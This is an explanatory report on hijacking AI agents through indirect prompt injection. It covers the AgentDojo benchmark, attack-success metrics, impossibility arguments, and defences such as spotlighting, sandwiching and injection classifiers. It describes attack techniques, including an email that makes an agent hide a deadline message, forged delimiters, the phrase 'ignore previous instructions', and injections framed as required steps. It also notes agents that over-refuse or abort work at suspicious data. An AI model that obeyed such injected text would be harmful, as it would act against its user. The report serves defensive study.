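# AI agent hijacking: the limits of existing defences and how to keep testing them

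## What agent hijacking is and how resistance to it is measured

Agent hijacking is an attack on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model operates other software to carry out tasks such as searching a mailbox, booking a hotel or editing files. The attacker puts instructions into something the agent will process, such as an email, a web page or a document, and the agent follows them even though its user didn't ask it to. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its initial experiments on the problem in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in data that a model will read rather than in the user's request. An injection counts as hijacking when it makes an agent take an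 unintended, harmful action.

Some prompt injections don't involve an agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's program that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The damage is limited to an undeserved interview. If the same model can also send emails, move money or run commands, an attacker can use hidden text to do anything those tools allow.

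### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works, and most agents work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a text, the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as listing the files in a folder. If the model makes a tool call, the software runs the operation, adds the result to the end of the prompt and submits the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. The model only emits structured requests, and ordinary code executes them, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the Claude models.

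He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injections, put the loop in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, the model's input at step t is

H(t) = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's task, each a for an action the agent has already taken and each o for an observation, the data that came back from a tool. Only s and u come from people whose orders the agent should follow. The observations come from wherever the tools reach, and strangers can write to many of those places. Once a single observation carries an injection, every later input carries it too.

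Developers label each part of the prompt with a role. Bolin lists the roles at OpenAI in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents also have a label for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But the model receives labels and contents as one sequence of text, and nothing in how the model works forces it to respect the labels. David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge where a passage comes from largely by its style, even when the style contradicts the label.

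A rule that the agent must ignore anything in its data that resembles an instruction would not work either, because whether a passage is an instruction depends on the request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is only material to report when the user asks for a summary, but carries a directive in another context. A user who tells an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to take the amount and account number from that file and act on them.

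### An example

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public hijacking competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model emits a tool call to fetch the inbox, and the software fetches the messages and adds them to the prompt. One is an urgent email about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. On the next pass, the model emits a second tool call that marks the deadline email as read, then writes a summary of everything else. The user reads the summary and misses the deadline.

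No software malfunctioned. The agent had permission to mark emails as read, the tool call was well formed, and marking emails is a normal part of sorting an inbox. Most agents keep a log that would show the stray action, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and intricate for people to check in practice, so an attack stays hidden if the final answer contains no trace of it. CAISI and most researchers call checking for urgent emails the user task and hiding the deadline the injection task.

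### Jailbreaks and agents that misbehave unprompted

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to persuade a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak differs from a prompt injection in that it overrides the designer's wishes rather than the user's. A model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse, as He and colleagues observe, because the request itself is harmful. An agent facing an injection still has a legitimate request to finish, so it has to ignore the attacker's text while using the data it needs, which often surrounds that text.

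Agents can also do harm without an attacker. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks through hostile data from uncompromised models that themselves threaten security, for instance by meeting a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose. NIST's announcement of the request described harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The two can look identical to an observer. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a mailbox deletes a folder of contracts. If it was following instructions in an email it found there, that is a hijacking, and a better filter on incoming text might have prevented it. If the agent took tidying too far, there was nothing to filter. Requiring the user's consent before any folder is deleted would have covered both cases.

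### AgentDojo

Much of the research on hijacking uses *AgentDojo*, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and invented data: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of injection tasks, and the test combines every user task with every injection task from the same setting.

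| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants the agent to forward a security code. User tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and attacker tasks take up to 20 steps. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so testers can place the injection in data the agent will have to fetch.

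After each run, a short program compares the simulated world before and after to check, for example, whether an email went to the attacker's address or the money was moved. If the task calls for an answer, the program checks that too. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over the easier method of asking a second language model to judge, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the agent can do the attacker's task at all.

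AgentDojo has grown since 2024. CAISI's extension, *agentdojo inspect*, added tasks in which the attacker steals data in bulk, and the main version now includes them. The *AgentDojo* edition in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made AI tests, has 14 injection tasks for the workspace, up from six in the original. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts over 900 pairs in all. AgentDojo scores from different years may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

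### The measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injection task. The definition of an attempt varies. In AgentDojo, it is one run of one pair, and every pair has equal weight. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, it is any try by any participant, so the rate would fall if many beginners took part, even if the models were no safer.

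An attacker who fails once can usually send another email, and since the output of a language model varies from run to run, the second identical email may work. *Success within k attempts* is the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

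With p at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and a hundred attempts about 63%.

The formula works for a single scenario but not when p is an average over several. If an attack always works in one scenario and never works in another, the average success rate is 50% however many attempts are made, but the formula gives 75% after two. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five injection tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula applied to the average would have predicted nearly 100%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts, and one who keeps sending the same text into a filter that always catches it will do worse. Measuring the success rate over k actual attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from p.

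Two other measures show how useful the agent is, which neither of these numbers does. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes when one is. Definitions of utility under attack differ, and the difference affects scores. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The formula of He and colleagues counts every run in which the agent finishes the user's task, so an agent that books the right hotel but also leaks the user's address would still get credit.

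The reason for reporting all of these together is easiest to see with invented numbers.

| Invented agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no defence | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when data looks suspicious | 78% | 10% | 1% |
| Ignores most injections and carries on | 78% | 74% | 3% |

The agent that refuses everything has the best attack success rate of the four, but it is useless. The agent that stops at the first sign of trouble is a less obvious failure because it works well when nothing looks suspicious, but anyone who can send it an email can stop its work. He and colleagues warn that training can produce this behaviour when the reward depends only on the outcome of the whole run, because the agent can learn to abort whenever its data looks odd.

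Real results vary in a similar way. On the published AgentDojo leaderboard, as Inspect Evals reproduces it, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 had a benign utility of 69%, a utility under attack of 50% and an attack success rate of 48%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 had 89%, 77% and 7% against the same attack, though both models are now long out of date. When Inspect Evals reran the benchmark with its own code for the agent loop, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 31% instead of 48%. The software around the model and the version of the tasks can evidently change the score as much as a decent defence would.

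Low attack success rates can also be misleading for other reasons. A weak model may follow the injection but fail to complete the attacker's task, and Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The agent may also never have reached the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that success against a small OpenAI model fell from 60% to 0% as the injection moved from the first tool result to the fifth. It counts runs that ended before the agent reached the injected text separately from runs in which the agent read the text and resisted. The test covered only 20 scenarios, but the distinction applies to any long task. A measured rate can also overstate an attack's success if the attacker's goal can come about by chance. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a model reviewing papers gave the result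 the attacker wanted for 3% of inputs that contained no injection.

### Defences, and attacks that adapt to them

Defences fall into two groups. Model-level defences aim to stop the model from following injected instructions, through prompting, filtering or training. System-level defences sit outside the model and restrict which actions can happen, even if the model follows an injected instruction. Human approval of consequential actions is a system-level defence because it holds back an action whatever the model has produced, although CAISI's request for information lists it as a separate group.

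The simplest way to test either kind is with a *static attack*, a pre-written injection that the tester uses unchanged against every defence. Static attacks take little effort to run and are repeatable, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a developer can very easily build a defence that stops any particular attack and little else. For this reason, they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Even a crude improvement, choosing the best of four stock phrasings for each pair, raised the success rate by a further 10%.

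An *adaptive attack* is adjusted to its target, but researchers use the term in two senses, which He and colleagues trace to two communities. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker usually knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it, which they call *defence-adaptive*. In computer security, the attacker more often tries an attack, watches the result and revises, which they call *iterative-adaptive*. An attack can be one without the other. A person who reads the description of a filter and writes one email to get past it is only defence-adaptive, while a program that rewrites its injection 300 times against an agent it knows nothing about is only iterative-adaptive. Nasr and colleagues call for attacks that are both, backed by a large computing budget, because they argue that a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware offers no real security. Since "adaptive" alone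 can mean either kind, a result is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what the attacker knew and how many tries the attacker had.

An attacker's knowledge of the victim, as distinct from knowledge of the defence, can also affect the success rate. When Debenedetti and colleagues gave their injection the correct names of the user and the model, its success rate rose only from 46% to 48%, but a wrong guess at either name cut it to about 23%. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues present their success rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn of conversation, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

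## Arguments that hijacking will persist, and the replies

Attack success rates describe only current agents, but the organisations that test for hijacking mostly expect later agents to have the same problem. CAISI predicted in its January 2025 post that hijacking would remain "a persistent challenge" as agents evolve. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, went further and called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

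Neither organisation has since withdrawn its forecast. About a year after its first post, CAISI published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which described hijacking as an "ongoing challenge" after participants in a Gray Swan competition had hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) advises developers to build systems that limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. By July 2026, OpenAI was presenting GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model so far, and credited this to training against GPT-Red, a model it had built to find injections.

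"Never fully solved" could mean that some text will always be able to hijack some agent, or that hijacking will stay common and harmful. Most of the arguments that hijacking will persist are about whether perfect prevention is possible, while the replies are mostly about how much harm imperfect prevention would allow.

### No boundary between instructions and data

The usual comparison is with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting into a command whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends a command with a gap where the name goes, and supplies the name only after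 the database has worked out what the command does. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, so nobody has to recognise malicious names, however many there are.

David C argues that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the parameterised query, which enforces a database's distinction between commands and values. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so whatever a developer inserts into a prompt is simply more text. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", security jargon for a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

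The history of SQL injection also shows that a fixable flaw can persist. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

There is a gap in the argument, though. A model with no built-in boundary might still learn one so well that it almost never makes a mistake. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to rule out a perfect version of this by proof. They consider a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory, and require that these depend only on what untrusted text means. If s is the trusted instructions, u and u′ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and C gives the probabilities of the control decisions, then

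C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

The proof has three steps. First, if trusted and untrusted passages are equally likely, anyone guessing which kind a passage is from the model's internal representation of it will be wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best guesser would be wrong 1% of the time. Second, untrusted text must feed into the same calculation that produces the control decisions, or the model couldn't use it. Third, there are endless ways to encode one meaning and training covers only some of them, so correct behaviour on those can't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

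In the last step of the proof, Pant and colleagues move from "training cannot guarantee the property" to "the property fails on some untried wording", which doesn't follow. A child who has practised a few hundred sums may well add every pair of numbers correctly. The property is also different from resistance to hijacking, since an agent that obeyed every injection, however phrased, would satisfy it. They also assume the overlap between internal representations, supporting it with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they tried five injection techniques on that model and another small one, both refused every time.

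Even if these replies are correct, nobody can certify a model as perfectly resistant based on its training alone. Pant and colleagues say this limit does not apply to designs that enforce a separation, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or by leaving tool permissions to a program outside the model. They cite ASIDE as an early step in that direction. This experimental design represents the same word differently depending on whether it arrives as instruction or data.

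### Useful agents act on what they read

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave an agent exposed to false data. Parameterised queries stop data from being run as commands, but they don't check whether it is true. They don't need to, because a database stores a false address the same way as a real one, whereas an agent has to decide what to do about the address.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that retrieving material has little value unless the material influences the answer. Often the material consists of instructions that the user would want the agent to follow. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox, and counts ignoring all such instructions as a failure in its own right. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents also follow configuration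 files they find while working.

How much an agent takes from its data depends on the request. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts user tasks into three levels:

- The user specifies everything, such as a new address to put on an account.
- The user names the action but leaves details to outside content, as with the bill in a file.
- The user leaves even the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

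In its tests, defences worked less well when a request left more for the agent to decide, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the task as well as the model. In the to-do list example, an attacker's entry may look just like one the user wrote.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this into a formal argument. An agent receives an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. In one possible world the approval is real, and in another an attacker has invented it. If everything the agent can see is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of paying the attacker is p, and its chance of refusing the honest claimant is 1 − p, so

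chance of wrongly paying + chance of wrongly refusing = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays out on 5% of emails like this one refuses 95% of the honest claimants who send them. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the emails don't contain the information it would need to tell honest claims from false ones.

The theorem depends on the two worlds looking the same to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. They also state that verification can remove them. An agent no longer faces the dilemma if it can look up the approval in the company's records, check a cryptographic signature or ask the user. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but this prediction is not part of the theorem. The result is best read as a limit on judging claims from text alone.

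They also tested two of Meta's injection filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which was a claim that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act in one email and a neutral request in the other. Given only the emails, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that a filter can't judge authority without knowing what the user asked for.

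The experiment is weaker evidence that false claims of authority are what mislead agents. When the user asked only for a summary, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, but also to 50% of the neutral ones. Most of its mistakes came from misunderstanding what the user had delegated.

### The attacker chooses last

A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing a product, but an attacker can then study the product, try different attacks and use whichever works. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, an attacker could write roughly 10^255 different texts of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but an attacker can still reword an injection in infinitely many ways, which is why David C warns against blocking known attack phrases.

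The number of possible texts is weak evidence by itself that hijacking will persist. A visitor to the shop's website can also type endless different things into the name box, but none of them can alter a parameterised query. The number matters when a defence has to decide from a text's content whether it is an attack. Two formal results concern defences of this kind.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt x has a danger score f(x) and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. A wrapper D preserves utility if it leaves safe prompts unchanged, so that D(x) = x, and it is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt z whose score is exactly τ. The wrapper changes none of them, so by continuity it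 can't change z either. The model therefore receives z, which isn't safe because its score isn't below τ, so the wrapper has failed to make every prompt safe.

The proof is sound, but z is only a borderline case. To show that clearly dangerous prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need to assume that the danger score rises steeply enough near the threshold and that the space of prompts has no gaps. Real text does have gaps, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. Their theorem for finite sets of prompts shows only that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A developer who wants to strip an injection out of an email would be happy with that. The results don't apply to filters that reject prompts, checks on the model's output, changes to training or architecture, or human review.

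Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a known amount of computation to solve. If an attacker hides a harmful request in one, a model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and comply, while a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there are models that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model of this kind, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They were also writing about harmful prompts in general, and their result doesn't cover an agent that doesn't solve puzzles in its email and follow the instructions hidden in them. They prove a similar theorem for output filters, but it applies only where harm is hard to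 recognise, which excludes simple checks such as whether a payment exceeds £100.

The attacker also chooses last only within a single round. Developers can then respond, and they have some advantages. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that tests each draft attack on a simulated copy of the victim and has access to the victim's full reasoning, which outsiders don't. Real attackers will usually have to refine an attack on the live system, and David C suggests watching for the failed tool calls this produces. The harm an attacker does before the developer responds then depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack.

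### What a test can establish

The attacker's freedom of choice puts a limit on any test that works by trying attacks. Let A be the set of all attacks open to a certain kind of attacker, for example anyone who can send the user one email. Let T be the attacks that the testers tried, and let s(a) be the true success rate of attack a over a fixed set of scenarios. Every attack in T is also in A, so

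highest s(a) in T ≤ highest s(a) in A

(If A is infinite, the right-hand side is the least upper bound.) The best result in a test is therefore a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability. Adding more attacks to T can raise the bound but can't lower it.

Tests that use only existing attacks can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. The strongest existing attack that CAISI tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack from its red-teaming exercise succeeded 81% of the time on the same model. The 11% was valid only as a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve. Similarly, after building GPT-Red, OpenAI described its own earlier models as "highly vulnerable" to the new attacker (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), though they had been just as vulnerable before GPT-Red existed.

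The inequality applies to true success rates, but a measured rate may be higher by luck. Picking the best of many noisy results makes this more likely, so testers should measure the winning attack again on fresh scenarios. CAISI did this by developing its attacks on some user tasks and measuring them on others. The success rate of the single best attack can also understate the danger from someone who tailors the text to each target. If two attacks each work in a different half of the scenarios, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who knows which to use will succeed every time.

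A test in which every attack fails gives a lower bound of zero, which provides no information about A. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But this upper bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300, and an attacker has no reason to choose attacks that way.

Dziemian and colleagues view their competition's success rates as an upper bound on those in ordinary use. This is consistent with the points above, because a test can overstate how often hijackings succeed in practice and still understate what the best attack would achieve.

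A developer has to reason about all attacks at once to get an upper bound on vulnerability itself. For example, if an agent has no payment tool, s(a) is zero for every attack that aims to make it pay someone, so nobody needs to test those attacks.

### More connections, more entry points

Developers keep giving agents new things to read. According to *ARGUS* (2026), an injection can enter through retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories, installed skills (files that teach an agent how to do a type of task), tool descriptions and messages from other agents. OpenAI considers a browser agent's exposed surface effectively unbounded, because it includes any web page. Skills are especially awkward because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them.

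An agent that reads more outside content is at greater risk of hijacking, even if each item is nearly harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 200 outside items for one task, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing an injection that works. The chance of at least one hijacking is then about 18%. A rate that is negligible for one email may therefore not be negligible for a long research task.

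Still, a new entry point isn't dangerous by itself. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of sources, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and sinks, which are capabilities that do harm in the wrong context. An attack needs one of each. Letting an agent read public forums adds little danger if the agent can only show its user a summary, although the summary could be false. If the agent can also send email, an attacker could use any forum post to try to get the user's data. Counting connections overstates the danger of adding the forums and understates the danger of adding email, which can be combined with every source the agent already reads.

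Extra data can also help an agent resist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether agents would carry out requests beyond what their user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of these requests when it had no record of earlier ones, and 7% when it had a history of legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 36% to 25%. The history had not been tampered with, however, and an attacker who could write to it might teach the agent the wrong limits.

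### The replies

Even if all four arguments are right, they don't show that hijacking will be a serious problem. None of the proofs sets a minimum success rate for real attacks, and a rate of one in a billion would be compatible with all of them. Pant and colleagues, whose theorem is the most sweeping, deny that it makes defence futile. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data spills out of its allotted space in a computer's memory and the computer runs it as code. Engineers spent about three decades containing that flaw with partial measures. Attackers found ways around many of these measures, but together they made attacks much more expensive.

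Some failure rates are already low. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, but more often on attacks through tools and outside content, the route hijacking takes. Whether 0.05% is low enough depends on volume and stakes. An attacker who reached a million agents at that average rate would hijack about 500. That might be tolerable if each hijacking led to an undeserved job interview, but might not be if each one emptied a bank account.

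Another reply is that society already copes with people being manipulated. People bank and shop online even though fraudsters still fool some of them, and employers let staff handle money even though some will fall for a convincing story. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, so it caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, though it adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

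The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that people vary, whereas a popular model runs in a great many copies, so an attacker can rehearse on one copy and use the result on the others. Some attacks also work across models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three models from OpenAI and Google, where they succeeded 63% to 93% of the time. But a developer can update every copy of a model in a day, which is impossible with people. The comparison is good support for the view that society can live with imperfect resistance, but we can't use it to estimate how much fraud to expect.

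The strongest reply is that an agent may not need a model that nobody can fool. A refund cap of £100 holds however persuasive the customer is, because the program that enforces it checks only the amount. An attacker can try endless wordings without getting past it, just as with a parameterised query. David C accordingly recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and the theorem of Pant and colleagues does not cover such safeguards. The four arguments are about what a model can be made to believe or attempt, so they have much less force against a limit of this kind.

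The limits still have to allow the actions that the user's task requires, though, and an attacker can exploit those actions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes injections that change which actions an agent takes from those that change only the actions' content, such as the recipient or the amount. Restricting an agent to a planned list of actions can stop some injections that have nothing to do with the task. It helps less when the user has asked for a payment and the attacker changes the payee. The attack that hid the deadline email would also have stayed within such a list. If a developer keeps tightening the limits, the agent will eventually refuse things that its user wants, like the refund that the head of department really did approve. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

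## Defences that act on the model and its input

Model-level defences change the prompt around the untrusted text, use a second program to screen what the agent reads or does, or retrain the model. All three methods stop many static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past most of the best-known defences of these kinds.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is a sentence in the developer's instructions telling the model not to obey anything in the data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection telling the model to reply with only a single keyword. The warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

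Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, alters the document as well as the instructions, so that the text itself shows where it came from. It has three versions:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document, and the instructions tell the model never to obey anything between the two.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "your invoice is attached" becomes "your^invoice^is^attached". The instructions explain that text marked in this way is data.
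- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which represents any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The instructions tell the model to decode the document and use it, but not to obey it.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3% when the model summarised a document, and to 8% when it answered questions about one. Encoding cut it to 0% for summarising and 1.8% for answering questions.

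Delimiting is easy to defeat. An attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the injection, so that part of the document appears to lie outside the delimiters, and Hines and colleagues advise against relying on this version. Datamarking is harder to forge if the software picks a new random mark for every prompt. Five characters from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible marks, so an attacker who has seen the mark in one prompt is unlikely to guess the next. The software should also place marks at random points, because otherwise text without spaces would have none. Encoding is less suitable for weaker models, which decode badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, although GPT-4 coped.

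A random mark prevents forgery, but the model can still obey marked text. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. The tones used different frequencies so that voices wouldn't trigger them by accident, but callers who produced the right tones could make free calls. Phone companies fixed the problem by sending the control signals through a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

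The marks may not work by showing where text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. It helped mainly by breaking the injection into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise an instruction. This protection depends on how text splits into tokens, and Google's researchers expect it to work poorly in some languages.

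### Repeating the user's request

Prompt Sandwiching puts the user's request both before and after the untrusted text. In an agent, the software repeats the request after each tool result. This reminder is meant to restore the influence of the original request, which may be thousands of words back by the time an injection distracts the model from it.

The position of a reminder makes a large difference. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compared several prompts on the small model Llama-7B, using an attack that falsely presents the user's task as complete and then starts a new one. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, 83% with a warning before the data, and 39% with a reminder of the task after it.

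Sandwiching is less suited to injections that don't compete with the user's task. According to Nasr and colleagues, a common technique is to present the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help then, because an agent that believes the claim will take the action to fulfil the request.

Results from single documents also don't carry over well to agents. He and colleagues ran five static attacks from AgentDojo and related work on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The average attack success rate was 33% with no defence, 29% with Spotlighting and 17% with Sandwiching. Spotlighting made almost no difference to an attack that imitates the markup separating chat messages. Sandwiching also raised average utility under attack from 44% to 49%. They were testing these methods as rivals to their own defence, and a larger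 model might make better use of Spotlighting's marks. Even so, the 3% that Hines and colleagues measured is a poor guide to how an agent will perform.

### Filtering incoming data

A filter tries to keep injections out of the agent's prompt without otherwise changing it. When a tool returns data, the software first passes it to a classifier, a program that scores how much a text resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the software withholds the data or stops the run. Meta's PromptGuard is a well-known example. Nasr and colleagues describe it and two similar detectors, Protect AI's and PIGuard, as versions of the small language model BERT trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks.

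This training makes filters good at catching familiar attacks. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard cut the success rate of a plain command to ignore previous instructions from 25% to zero. But an attack that imitates the agent's tool descriptions still succeeded 31% of the time, down from 42% without the filter. PIGuard cut that attack's success rate to 4%, though it let through some of the plain commands that PromptGuard stopped.

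Many successful injections look like ordinary business messages, such as a note about company policy. A classifier can't identify them from the message alone, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more injections but also flag more legitimate messages.

DataSentinel checks incoming data for injections by adding it to a prompt that gives a language model a trivial job, such as repeating a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, DataSentinel flags the data as an injection. This can detect injections with unfamiliar wording, as long as they disrupt the trivial job. Nasr and colleagues found that an injection can instead redefine the agent's real task while still letting the model repeat the secret word.

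### False alarms and missed attacks

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents read 100,000 documents a month and that 1 in 1,000 contains an injection. The filter detects 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It catches 95 of the 100 malicious documents and lets 5 through. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 91% of its 1,094 alarms are false.

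The developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. The figures below are also invented and cover the same 100,000 documents.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks that pass | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 56% |

False alarms matter more in long tasks. If an agent reads 200 harmless documents per task and each document has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the filter will block at least one of them in 87% of tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this falls to 18%. Asking the user about every alarm would avoid losing the documents, but users who find that nine alarms in ten are false may start approving everything.

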